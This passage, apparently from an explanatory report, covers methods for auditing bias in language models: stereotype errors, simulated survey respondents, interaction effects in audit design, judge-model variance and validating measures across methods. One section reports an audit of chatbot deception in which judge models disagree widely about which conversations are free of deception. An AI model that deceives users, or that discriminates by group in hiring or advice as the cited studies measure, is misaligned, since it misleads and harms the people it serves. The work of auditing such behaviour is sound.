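Suppose a model with that accuracy answers 1,000 questions and makes 20 errors, of which 15 follow the stereotype. Its score is 1, which looks negligible, even though three times as many errors follow the stereotype as oppose it. Twenty errors are also too few to measure their direction well, since the 95% interval for the stereotyped share runs from about 53% to 89%. A model that makes no errors scores exactly zero, as GPT-4o-mini did on gender, race and sexual orientation in Feng and colleagues' test, but that score doesn't show which way the model would lean if it had to choose.

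For some uses, a model that correctly answers "not enough information" to an ambiguous question has done what the user needs. But a manager who must interview one of two similar candidates can't use that answer, and if the model picks one, it may show a preference that the test could not record.

High accuracy can hide persona effects in the same way. In the knowledge task, Qwen 2.5 Plus answered 96% of the psychology questions correctly with every persona, so no persona could do much better. This doesn't fully explain the result, because Qwen's accuracy in mathematics also varied little between personas, even though it was only 65% to 68%.

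Refusals can conceal bias too, because a model that declines to answer gives the auditor nothing to compare.

### Survey answers that only look real

Simulated respondents can also give believable answers with accurate averages while the relationships between those answers are wrong. In an early test, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, 2024) had ChatGPT rate social and political groups as various personas. Its average ratings closely matched those of a large American survey. Later studies have looked beyond the averages.

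*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) uses a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about organisational change, engagement and performance at work. The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, job role and education, and had each model fill in the questionnaire as each person. They used a similarity score from 0 to 1 to measure how closely a set of answers resembled the full human sample. The score combines how often each answer was chosen, how the answers correlate, how consistent they are, and how they differ between groups.

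| Source of the answers | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The same 100 employees | 0.89 |
| A statistical program fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.82 |
| The best language model | 0.81 |
| The average of all 37 models' answers | 0.56 |

The statistical program, a Gaussian copula, reproduces how common each answer is and how strongly answers correlate, without processing the questions' meaning. It needs real answers from similar people, which a researcher who turns to simulation may not have. But its score shows that a method can achieve high similarity without understanding the people in the survey.

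Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also trained a classifier to distinguish simulated respondents from real ones. Given one of each, it would correctly identify the simulated one 99% of the time for a typical model and 97% for the hardest model to detect. It could not distinguish the statistical program's answers from real ones. The models chose the middle of the rating scale more often than people did, and the ends less often.

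Such answers can even look better than real data. Researchers often use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to check whether questions on the same subject get consistent answers. In 79% of the combinations of model and scale, the simulated answers were more consistent than the human ones. A researcher who relied on this check would have mistaken the extra consistency for a sign of quality, when it was a symptom of the problem.

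The problem became visible when the researchers used the simulated data to fit an equation that predicts people's work performance from their attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real employees. The equation explained 28% of the variation in performance when it was fitted to data from other real employees. With simulated data, it did worse on average than giving everyone the same prediction, and it fell below that baseline for 20 of the 37 models. Four models matched the human result, but the model with the highest similarity score was not one of them.

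The simulated answers also contained relationships that the human data did not support. The researchers tested seven chains in which one measure might affect another through a third. None was statistically clear among the real employees, but four were clear in the models' pooled answers. The pooled sample is much larger than the human one, which makes small effects easier to detect, but two of the seven were still clear in a typical model's answers alone, which came from at most 100 simulated people.

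### Group differences behind a correct average

Errors in the relationships between answers can create bias by turning a persona into a stereotype. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, on 52 attitude questions. They measured constraint, which is how closely a person's opinions on different subjects are related.

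One of their measures is the share of all variation that a single underlying dimension, such as left versus right, can explain. If every pair of k questions has the same positive correlation r, that share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair of 52 questions has a correlation of 0.1, the main dimension explains 12% of the variance in answers, and at 0.3 it explains 31%. Moderately stronger correlations can therefore make a varied population look largely sorted along one dimension. The simulated respondents had substantially higher constraint than real people, with too much weight on the main dimension and too little on the others. Controlling for demographic traits removed far more of the constraint in the models than in people, which suggests that the models derive many opinions from the same few traits.

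A correct average can hide exaggerated differences between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 55% of one group and 45% of the other say yes. A model that simulates 95% and 5% still gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right, because its errors of +40 and −40 points cancel, as the gaps under the two hiring prompts did. But group membership explains 81% of the variation among the simulated people, compared with 1% among the real ones.

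Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found real cases almost this extreme. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in simulated answers. They also used simulated answers from four models to choose which group to target with a product or message. The simulated gaps between groups were two to four times as large as the real ones, and the choice of group was wrong in 50% to 72% of cases.

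One explanation for why simulations can succeed on averages and fail on individuals is that models give answers close to what is typical for a profile, whereas real people with the same profile differ from one another. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) found this pattern in 14,000 simulated respondents, built from real participants in the European Social Survey and compared with them on 15 questions. The persona explained 19% of the variation in the real answers. In the simulated answers, the variation explained by the persona was equal to 62% of the total variation in the real answers with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 47% with GPT-5-mini.

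The correlation between a simulated answer and the real person's answer was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Much of the error arises because the profile doesn't contain enough information to determine an individual's opinions. If a profile explains 19% of the variation in people's answers, even the best possible prediction from it would have a correlation of just 0.44 (the square root of 0.19) with those answers.

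Newer models still have this problem. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested three models, including GPT-6.1-Sol, on American surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the simulated answers as in people's answers. GPT-6.1-Sol exceeded the human correlations by the most, although it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform. Adjusting the simulated answers to match the human averages still left the correlations too high.

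Bang and colleagues also tried common remedies, such as a higher temperature, instructions to be diverse, and longer life stories. These made the simulated population look more varied, but mostly by making each persona's answers more random. With the Qwen model, personas answered repeated questions only 33% to 59% as consistently as people did ten days apart. Someone who measured only variety would have mistaken this added randomness for an improvement.

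Not every study finds exaggerated group differences. In the Lithuanian survey, changing a persona from non-manager to manager shifted the model's answers by 0.49 standard deviations of people's answers, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing the persona's gender shifted them by only 0.06, and people showed no clear gender difference. Studies may disagree partly because they measure exaggeration differently. When simulated answers vary less than real ones, a group difference of the correct size explains a larger share of the variation. For two groups of equal size, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations explains 5% of the variation, but about 17% if the spread within each group is halved. Measurement can't fully explain the disagreement, because Chen and colleagues found that the gaps themselves were too large.

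Models can also make groups too similar. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), simulated answers were often very similar for groups that disagreed strongly in reality. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could reproduce the correlations between people's attitudes, even on dissimilar topics. In that study, the model predicted people's attitudes from their other attitudes, which give it more information than a demographic profile does. The direction of the error therefore depends on the task, and an auditor can't correct for it by assuming that simulated groups always differ too much.

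### First impressions in interviews

Experts can also be too easily convinced at first. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 researchers who interview people for their work to use a language model to recreate one of their recent interviews. Each researcher described a participant in the prompt, asked questions, and had the transcript of a real interview open for comparison.

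The researchers were sceptical at first, but were surprised by how closely the model's stories resembled those of their participants. After several more questions, they began to notice that the model's answers felt less tangible than the participants' and lacked context, and that it was unclear whose experience they represented. Some researchers worried that using such answers would erase the views of the communities they study.

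The researchers knew they were talking to a model, so this did not test whether they could detect one. Some of their objections were not about accuracy, such as the objection that a simulated participant cannot consent to research. But the change in their judgement matters for any audit that relies on readers, because someone who reads one answer from each persona would see only the part of the interview that impressed these experts.

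### When a surface check is enough

A surface check is still useful for screening because it takes little effort and can reveal obvious failures, but passing it can be weak evidence that a configuration is unbiased. Suppose 20 of 100 configurations are biased, and a set of direct questions flags 8 of the biased ones and 4 of the 80 unbiased ones. Two thirds of the flagged configurations are biased, so a flag is strong evidence of a problem and shows the company where to look first. But 12 of the 88 that pass are also biased, which is 14%, only slightly below the original 20%.

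Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose inexpensive quality checks for this early stage, before a full comparison with survey data. Some uses may also need less accuracy. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that nearly all of their models got the direction of the main relationships right, so they consider simulated answers good enough for a pilot study that needs only the likely direction of an effect, but not good enough to replace a human sample.

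A related objection is that a hidden association matters only if it affects what the model does. Hullman suggests judging a demonstration of bias by how likely the task is to come up in real use and by how the model compares with the alternatives, such as people making the same decision. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the predictive value of such associations is disputed, and present their test as a first indicator of where to look.

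Bai and colleagues' evidence linking word associations to discriminatory decisions comes from GPT-4. Each one-point rise in the word-association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If a model with a score of 0 discriminated half the time, one with a score of 1 would do so 73% of the time. But GPT-4 completed both tasks in a single prompt, so it may have kept its decision consistent with the word list it had just written. The decision task also closely resembled the association test, as they acknowledge.

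Other results suggest that a strong word association doesn't guarantee a hiring gap of the same size, or even in the same direction. Feng and colleagues' three models had nearly maximal word-association scores, yet the 2024 OpenAI model in Gao and colleagues' callback test slightly favoured Black names. The two studies may not have used the same models, however.

To settle the question, researchers would have to measure associations and realistic decisions in separate conversations, across many models and prompts. An association score is worth including in an audit if it predicts the decision gap in new configurations better than direct questions alone. If it doesn't, auditors should test the decision directly. A stronger experiment would weaken an association through training and measure whether the decisions change. For simulated respondents, the equivalent is to make each practical choice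 twice, once from simulated answers and once from new human answers, and count how often the two differ.

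## Designing an audit that can detect interactions

A company that screens job applicants with a language model might plan to adopt a new prompt, a senior recruiter persona and a new model. With an old and a new setting for each, and male and female applicants, there are 16 combinations of group and configuration (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), called cells. The company must decide what it wants to know before it collects data for any of them.

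### The decision and the population

Many decisions don't require estimating interactions. If the company will launch the three changes together and keep them together, it needs to measure only the gap between men and women in that configuration, which takes two cells. It needs to estimate interactions if it wants to know which change caused a gap, or to replace one part later without repeating the whole audit.

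The company also has to decide which applicants the result should cover. *New Report*, published by the American standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The same distinction applies to résumés. If the company cares only about 500 particular résumés, the uncertainty comes from random variation in the model's answers. If the 500 stand for future applicants, another 500 could have given a different gap, so the interval has to be wider. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set but not in the wider population.

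Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, recommend recording such choices in a written specification. ASSERT, a set of tools from Microsoft, runs an audit from a specification that names the concept, the unit to score, the population and the quantity to estimate. For the screening company, these could be gender bias, a single application, next year's applicants for office jobs, and the difference in callback rates in percentage points. The company should also write down the smallest difference that would change its decision, because the sample size depends on it.

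### Why changing one factor at a time fails

Box (1989) notes in *Do Interactions Matter?* that many engineers learned to study several factors by changing one at a time, but that this method "does not take care of interactions". Suppose the gap is 2 points in favour of men in each of three configurations: the current prompt with no persona, the new prompt with no persona, and the current prompt with the persona. The company would see these results whether the gap with both changes is 2 points or 10. Testing more résumés in these three configurations cannot settle the question, because none of them combines the new prompt with the persona.

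A crossed design also estimates main effects more precisely. With 400 responses, an auditor who changes one factor at a time gets about 133 responses for each of three configurations, and estimates each main effect by comparing two of these groups. If the auditor instead spreads the 400 responses evenly over all four combinations of prompt and persona, each main effect compares 200 responses with 200. For a yes-or-no outcome where half the answers are "yes" (a variance of 0.25), this reduces the standard error of each effect from 6.1 percentage points to 5.

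Every extra factor with two settings doubles the number of cells, so the company should cross only the parts it may change separately. It can vary the rest at random, including the paraphrases of each prompt and persona, the order of the answer options and the names. If a persona is tested in only one wording, its whole effect could come from one phrase. Spreading a fixed number of calls over many templates also greatly reduced the error in the audits that Gan and colleagues simulated.

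### The cost of each interaction

If each cell has n independent responses, a contrast between 2ᵏ cells has a standard error of

√(2ᵏ × 0.25 / n)

because the random errors of all the cells add up. The table applies this to the company's audit.

| Question | Cells | Standard error with 100 responses per cell | Responses per cell for a standard error of 2 points | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
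| Is there a gap? | 2 | 7 points | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| Does the persona change the gap? | 4 | 10 points | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Does that change depend on the prompt? | 8 | 14 points | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Does that dependence differ between models? | 16 | 20 points | 10,000 | 160,000 |

Each factor added to the interaction quadruples the total number of responses needed for the same standard error. With a standard error of 2 points, the 95% interval is about ±4 points, and the audit would detect a true contrast of 5.6 points only 80% of the time. With 100 responses per cell, a four-way contrast would have to be about 56 points to be detected that often.

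Interactions may also be smaller than main effects, which further increases the sample size needed. Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) combines this with the larger standard error of an interaction, which in a balanced experiment is twice that of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, it is four times as hard to distinguish from zero, so the sample has to be 4², or 16, times as large. The doubled standard error follows from arithmetic, but the halved effect is a guess about typical sizes. That guess doesn't hold for a crossover, in which the main effect can be zero and the interaction large.

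Matched applications greatly reduce the response counts in the table. When the same résumé appears once with a man's name and once with a woman's, differences between résumés cancel out, and only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. In Gao and colleagues' callback test, GPT-3.5-turbo's answers differed in 5.8% of pairs, so the variance of one pair's gap was about 0.058, compared with 0.5 for two unrelated applicants when half the answers are "yes". At that variance, the four-way contrast needs about 1,160 responses per cell instead of 10,000.

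The company can also estimate a lower-order contrast more precisely by averaging it over the other factors. In the 16-cell audit with 100 responses per cell, an estimate of the persona's effect on the gap, averaged over both prompts and both models, uses all 1,600 responses. Its standard error is 5 points, compared with 10 points for an estimate from a single prompt and model.

The calls may cost little. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, made 50,760 short calls for about $12. At that rate, 160,000 calls would cost about $38, though long résumés and larger models cost more. Getting independent observations is harder, because sending the same 100 résumés 100 times each does not provide the same information as sending 10,000 different ones.

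### Null personas

Adding any words to a prompt can change a model's answers, so an auditor needs to know how much of a persona's effect comes from its meaning. Yin and Huang (2025), in *DIF*, tested this with 1,000 school maths questions and eight small and medium-sized open models. The system prompt began "You are a helpful American assistant", and they inserted one of 21 identities, such as "Asian" or "Female", before "American". Their bias score starts from the average percentage by which a model's number of correct answers differed from its result with the plain prompt:

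bias = average of |s₀ − sᵢ| / s₀

where s₀ is the number of correct answers with the plain prompt and sᵢ is the number with identity i. Because the formula ignores the direction of each difference, even pure noise produces a score above zero.

Yin and Huang created null personas, which had randomly generated strings in place of identities. In four of the eight models, real identities changed the results significantly more than the random strings did. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the four, although its average difference was only 0.7%. Llama 3 8B had a larger average difference, 1.2%, but the researchers could not distinguish it from the effect of random strings. An auditor who compared only the raw scores would have drawn the opposite conclusion about which of the two models reacts to identity.

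Random strings are not a perfect control, because a model may treat "xqzv American" as a typing error, so it would help to also test harmless real words such as "left-handed". For its recruiter persona, the screening company could similarly write descriptions of the same length about irrelevant hobbies. It should test these null personas under both prompts and in both models to see how large a contrast can get when the persona has no relevant content.

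### Realistic users

Auditors can use null personas to isolate a cause, but learn little from them about how a model treats real users. In Situated Interaction Auditing, a framework that Abeliuk and colleagues propose, the auditor changes the user's name, stated identity or writing style but not what the user asks for. The request keeps the same wording when the name or stated identity changes, but only has to ask for the same thing when the writing style changes. Auditors should use cues that people actually use and test them separately and in crossed combinations, preferably over several turns of conversation. They should also choose several outcomes in advance, such as the tone, complexity and factual content of the advice, because unequal treatment in open-ended answers may not show up in any single number.

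Abeliuk and colleagues tried this with Chilean names that signal gender and social status. Each Spanish message opened with the user's name and asked for advice in one of nine areas. Most differences were small, but employment advice varied with status. GPT-4o mini's tone was more positive towards users with high-status names, by 0.48 standard deviations, while Qwen 2.5 7B's was more positive towards those with low-status names, by 0.37. Both differences were statistically significant at the 0.1% level, so the reversal is unlikely to be chance, even though they focused on employment because its effects were largest. The newer Qwen 3.6 27B showed no clear difference in tone.

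They also found that GPT-4o mini wrote sentences that were 0.69 standard deviations more complex for high-status men than for low-status men, with no clear difference between high-status and low-status women. This suggests that gender and status interact, but the paper's main text does not include a test of whether the effect of status differs between men and women.

An audit needs a separate rule for counting refusals. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) leaves refusals and unclear answers out of the bias scores and reports their rates separately, which shows whether a model refuses more often when the prompt mentions a person's group. If the refusal rates differ, the screening company should also calculate the gap with every refusal counted as a rejection, because an applicant the model refuses to assess does not get an interview.

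### Repeating the same call

An audit also has to measure how much answers vary when the same test is repeated. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4.1 as a judge model to compare two other models' answers to 500 coding and maths prompts. The fully crossed design combined two sets of judging criteria, two output formats and two task descriptions, and Yorke ran each of the eight versions at least twice at temperature zero.

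Rerunning the default version changed the overall score by only about one point out of 100, but it changed the result (a win, a loss or a tie) on 21.2% of the prompts. To find the effect of an instruction, Yorke subtracted this background variation:

excess = share of results that differ between two versions − average share that differ between reruns of each version

Adding a sentence that described the task as coding assistance changed 23.3% of the results. Reruns changed 21.2% of the results without the sentence and 17.7% with it, an average of about 19.5%, so adding the sentence changed only 3.8 percentage points more than rerunning did.

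Because the design is crossed, the published scores can also be used to check whether two instructions interact. The average score was 53.45 with the default version, 52.96 with criteria that put accuracy first, 49.36 when the judge returned only a verdict, and 49.48 with both changes. The two-way contrast is 0.6 points (49.48 − 52.96 − 49.36 + 53.45), which is small compared with the uncertainty of about ±1.5 points in each change. In these data, the two effects on the average score appear to add.

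A few repeats of each combination are enough for most purposes. *Reliability*, a Stanford textbook chapter, lists replication as a condition for estimating an interaction, because with only one response per combination, the highest-order interaction can't be separated from random noise. Further repeats add little. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Messing found that asking every question three times wasted two thirds of the calls. Using the calls for more questions, and then for more wordings, halved the error compared with using a single wording.

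### Total evaluation error

Random variation between calls is only one source of error. Messing's total evaluation error is a method for measuring several sources together in a small pilot and predicting how precise a larger audit would be. It builds on generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to find out how much a test result depends on the particular questions, examiners and occasions.

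Messing's safety example used 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Each item consisted of a risky request and a model's response to it, and three judge models decided whether the response was safe. They did so with five wordings of their instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats. Leaving out temperature, the model for each score is

score = overall average + item + prompt + judge + item × prompt + item × judge + prompt × judge + noise

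This is a mixed model if it contains both fixed effects, for the specific settings the auditor wants to compare, and random effects, for settings that represent a larger set. The judge term is how much more lenient a judge is than the average judge. The prompt × judge term captures the effect of wordings that make one judge more lenient and another stricter. The variance of each term is called its variance component.

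For N items, V wordings, M judges and R repeats, the variance of the average score is

σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(item × prompt)/(NV) + σ²(item × judge)/(NM) + σ²(prompt × judge)/(VM) + σ²(noise)/(NVMR)

Each variance component shrinks only when the auditor adds more of what it depends on. Adding a thousand items does not reduce the error from a lenient judge, because σ²(judge) is not divided by N, the number of items. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about adding scenarios and repeated answers.

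Larger samples can make an ordinary confidence interval less trustworthy. In a simulation by Messing, one judge with one wording scored comparisons of chatbots. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% interval contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around the result for that judge and wording.

### A projection by hand

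In the safety example, with five wordings and three judges, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average. The item-by-judge interaction accounted for 16.7%, the prompt-by-judge interaction for 12.4%, and prompt wording alone for less than 0.5%.

These shares are enough to estimate the error of other designs, on a scale where the original design's variance is 100. Using one judge instead of three triples the judge and item × judge terms, and using one wording instead of five multiplies the prompt term by five. Doing both multiplies the prompt × judge term by 15, because its divisor falls from 15 to 1. The table uses 0.5 as the share for prompt wording and holds everything else constant.

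| Source | 5 wordings, 3 judges | 1 wording, 1 judge | 3 wordings, 3 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8 | 131.4 | 43.8 |
| Item × judge | 16.7 | 50.1 | 16.7 |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4 | 186.0 | 20.7 |
| Prompt | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Everything else | 26.6 | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Total | 100.0 | 396.6 | 108.6 |

The standard error is proportional to the square root of the total. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each multiplies the standard error by √(108.6/396.6), or 0.52, a reduction of 48%. Messing reports a 49% reduction for this change, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats costs 120 times as much as the simplest design and reduces the error by only another 3%.

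In the simplest design, prompt wording alone contributes less than 1% of the variance, but its interaction with the judge contributes 47%, more than any other source. An auditor who averaged over judges would have seen that wording made almost no difference and might have stopped varying it. A result from one judge would then have depended heavily on which wording that judge received. Auditors therefore need to estimate a factor's interactions in a pilot before dropping it, even if it has almost no main effect.

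*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found a similar pattern when several judge models scored answers in many languages. The prompting strategy by itself explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, while its interaction with the judge explained 5.6%. One judge, Gemma 27B, gave unusually low scores only with the simplest prompt, which may account for much of the interaction.

Messing's percentages are uncertain. If judges' leniency follows a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from three judges runs from about a quarter of the estimate to almost forty times it. In an April 2026 version of the paper, doubling the number of items brought the largest gain in the safety example, but in a later version, adding judges did. The percentages also depend on the scale. In the April analysis, the item-by-judge interaction explained 44% of the variation in individual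 scores when measured in probabilities and 87% when measured in log-odds. The two figures differ because 94% of the responses were safe.

### Applying the method to a bias score

Messing's example concerns an average safety score, but the same method works for bias if the auditor replaces each score with a gap. For every résumé, the screening company subtracts the woman's result from the man's and estimates how much this gap varies between résumés, wordings and models. A wording that helps men and women equally cancels out in the subtraction, so a wording adds to the variance only if it changes the gap.

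The company wants to compare two particular personas and two particular models, so these are fixed effects. Résumés and paraphrases are random effects. The same résumé appears in many cells, so the responses can't all be treated as independent. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) analyzed 14,988 bias scores from prompts that recurred in six languages, and for the same reason used a mixed model with a random effect for each prompt.

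A small pilot can guide the main audit. Messing found that one led to the same general recommendations as a run 4.5 times as large. If having every judge model score every answer costs too much, the judges can take turns, which Zhu and colleagues show is the best way to divide the work. The rotation should be the same for men and women, so that a lenient judge does not create a gap between their scores. But if only one judge scores each answer, the audit cannot separate the item-by-judge interaction from noise.

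### Many tests and unclear results

Seven contrasts in the company's audit measure changes in the gap: three two-way interactions, three three-way and one four-way. If none of these effects exists and the tests are independent, there is about a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) that at least one p-value will be below 0.05. The company can avoid most of this risk of a false positive by naming one or two main contrasts in advance and labelling the rest exploratory.

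An audit that runs several tests usually needs to correct for the added chance of false alarms. With seven tests, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, which suits a first search through hundreds of contrasts. *Safety Alignment Illusion* used both methods, while Addis, the test for combined identities, corrects using the largest values from artificial data without interactions.

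The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover everything the auditor looked at. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that they corrected for the number of words within each comparison but not across all advice areas, models and outcomes.

A statistically non-significant interaction does not show that effects add. If the company cares about changes of 2 points or more, a confidence interval from −1.5 to 1.2 points supports addition because it excludes changes that large. An interval from −6 to 9 points is also non-significant, but it is too wide to tell whether the effects add. Reports should therefore give the interval for every planned contrast.

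### Specification curves

Even a careful audit involves choices that another auditor could reasonably make differently, such as which model to use as the judge or how much evidence to require before counting a violation. A specification curve shows the result under every combination of these choices. Each point is the result of one complete version of the analysis. The points are usually sorted from lowest to highest, and a strip below the curve shows the settings behind each one.

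Fogliato and colleagues drew such a curve for an audit of deception. A simulated user held 120 conversations with GPT-5.5, and a judge model decided whether each one was free of deception. At baseline, 82% were judged free of deception. Generating new conversations with the same settings gave 82% to 87%, so the researchers treated changes within that range as noise. Changing the judge gave results from 80% to 95% on identical conversations. Replacing the simulated user raised the result above 90%, and so did requiring stronger evidence before the judge flagged a conversation.

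They then had three models judge one another and themselves. The table shows the percentage of conversations without deception.

| Judge | GPT-5.5 tested | Opus 4.7 tested | Grok 4.3 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 scores 18 points higher than Opus 4.7 when GPT-5.5 is the judge and 17 points lower when Opus is. Changing the judge therefore shifts the gap between the two models by 35 points, with a 95% interval of roughly ±13 if all the results are treated as independent. Messing's decomposition does not include this kind of interaction between tested model and judge, so a bias audit that uses judge models to compare models has to have every judge score every tested model.

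If 70 of the 100 points on a specification curve show a gap in favour of men, this does not mean that the probability of bias is 70%, because the points share data and the auditor chose which versions to include. Sorting the points can also hide an interaction by separating configurations that differ in only one setting. The screening company should therefore also plot the gap for each persona, with one line per prompt and one panel per model. Lines that aren't parallel suggest an interaction on the chosen scale, which the auditor can then check against the intervals.

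The company should publish the gap in all eight configurations alongside the curve, with the number of refusals, the exact model versions and the dates. Readers can then calculate contrasts that the auditor did not consider. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that a difference should not decide a release if it is smaller than the shift caused by reasonable alternative settings.

### Model updates and untested factors

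An audit measures models as they were when it was run. Providers may change a model without changing its name, so auditors should use a fixed version where one is available. Yorke used a fixed version for the main experiment, but had also run the default version in May and August 2026 under a model name that did not fix the version. Between those months, 19.3% of the results changed, no more than between reruns on a single day, so there is no sign that an update affected this test. Rerunning a small part of an audit every month would reveal larger changes.

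When the company replaces its model, the old estimates of how personas and prompts affect the gap may no longer hold. Rechecking only the average gap could miss a persona that has become harmful with one prompt and helpful with another, so the new model needs at least a small crossed test of personas and prompts.

An audit can detect an interaction with a factor only if it varies that factor. If every application is in English, the company can't tell whether its persona creates a gap in Spanish. For this reason, *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* compared each model's bias on the same scenario in English and Mandarin. Randomly varying the paraphrases helps the results generalize to similar wordings, but not to a new kind of task.

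The test items can also leave out part of the problem. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark without coded hate speech, which would produce precise but incomplete results. Fogliato and colleagues add that more test conversations reduce uncertainty only about conversations of the same kind. To apply a result to real users, an auditor has to show that the test cases resemble what those users write.

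## Cross-checking bias measures against each other and against people

An audit can measure the wrong thing precisely. If a multiple-choice test mainly records how readily a model answers "unknown", adding questions and paraphrases only measures that tendency more precisely. To find out whether the score reflects bias, an auditor has to check whether measures with different weaknesses support the same conclusion, which researchers call triangulation.

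Triangulation requires different tests, because repetitions of one test share its weaknesses. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between measurements made with methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between measurements made with methods as different as possible. They treat the two as ends of a scale. Agreement among a model's answers to five synonymous questions about a stereotype is near the reliability end, while agreement between those answers and the model's hiring decisions is closer to the validity end.

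Agreement between two bias tests doesn't prove that they measure bias. If both rank twenty models in the same order, but a reading comprehension test also produces that order, both may be measuring comprehension. Campbell and Fiske therefore ask that measures of the same trait agree (convergent validity) and that measures of different traits not agree too closely (discriminant validity).

### Two biases measured in two ways

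To check both requirements, Campbell and Fiske measure several traits with several methods and put all the correlations in one table, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. In this invented example, an auditor measures gender bias and race bias in 50 models, each with multiple-choice questions and with hiring decisions. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between two runs of the same test.

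| | Gender, questions | Race, questions | Gender, hiring | Race, hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, questions | (0.80) | | | |
| Race, questions | 0.60 | (0.80) | | |
| Gender, hiring | 0.20 | 0.00 | (0.80) | |
| Race, hiring | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

A model's gender bias score with one method, multiple-choice or hiring, hardly predicts its gender score with the other and doesn't predict its race score with the other at all. Within each method, however, gender and race scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.60 in the multiple-choice results. An auditor who had only one set of results might therefore conclude that models with a strong gender bias usually have a strong race bias too.

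The figures assume that each score is the sum of the model's actual bias (20% of the variance), a habit that affects both tests with the same method (60%), and noise (20%). The biases and habits are all uncorrelated with one another. The correlation between two tests is then the share of variance they have in common, which is 0.20 for the same bias measured by different methods and 0.60 for different biases measured by the same method. With multiple-choice questions, the habit could be a tendency to avoid answering "unknown", which raises both bias scores. If the actual biases accounted for 60% of the variance and the habits for 20%, the 0.60s and 0.20s in the table would swap.

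Under Campbell and Fiske's criteria, the correlation between two measures of the same trait should be clearly above zero. Here it is 0.20, and with 50 models the 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.45, which includes zero. The correlation is higher than the one between tests that share neither trait nor method, as the criteria require. It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured with the same method, but it is not. With three or more traits, the correlations between traits should also follow the same pattern whichever method the auditor uses.

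The method dominates this table because it raises some models' scores more than others', an interaction between model and method. The auditor can also use configurations instead of models as the rows, to find out whether personas that increase bias on one measure also increase it on another. Either way, the table needs many rows, because with ten models a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.89.

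Campbell and Fiske found few complete matrices in the psychology of their time, and in most of them the measurement method affected the correlations more than the trait did. In one from the 1930s, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. Ratings of different traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, while ratings of a trait correlated with a word-association test for the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16.

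### Language-model tests that disagree

Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, review several comparisons of early bias tests for language models in which measures of supposedly the same bias were not positively related. One popular word-association measure sometimes gave contradictory results for word lists with similar meanings. They recommend the multitrait-multimethod matrix for such cases, and point out that no bias measure is good enough to serve as a standard for the others. They also warn that a model's ability can confound its bias score, since a small model that doesn't understand the prompt may answer at random, treat all groups alike and appear less biased than a larger one.

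Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, examined 90 bias tests from 77 papers and found that 22% did not make clear how an unbiased model should behave. In one test, the model fills in the country in "People who came from ___ are pirates". It isn't obvious that a fair model should give Austria the same probability as Somalia, since Austria has no coast. Two tests that assume different ideals can disagree without either being faulty. Researchers could rarely have noticed such disagreements, because 74% of the tests covered three models or fewer, too few for a useful correlation between tests.

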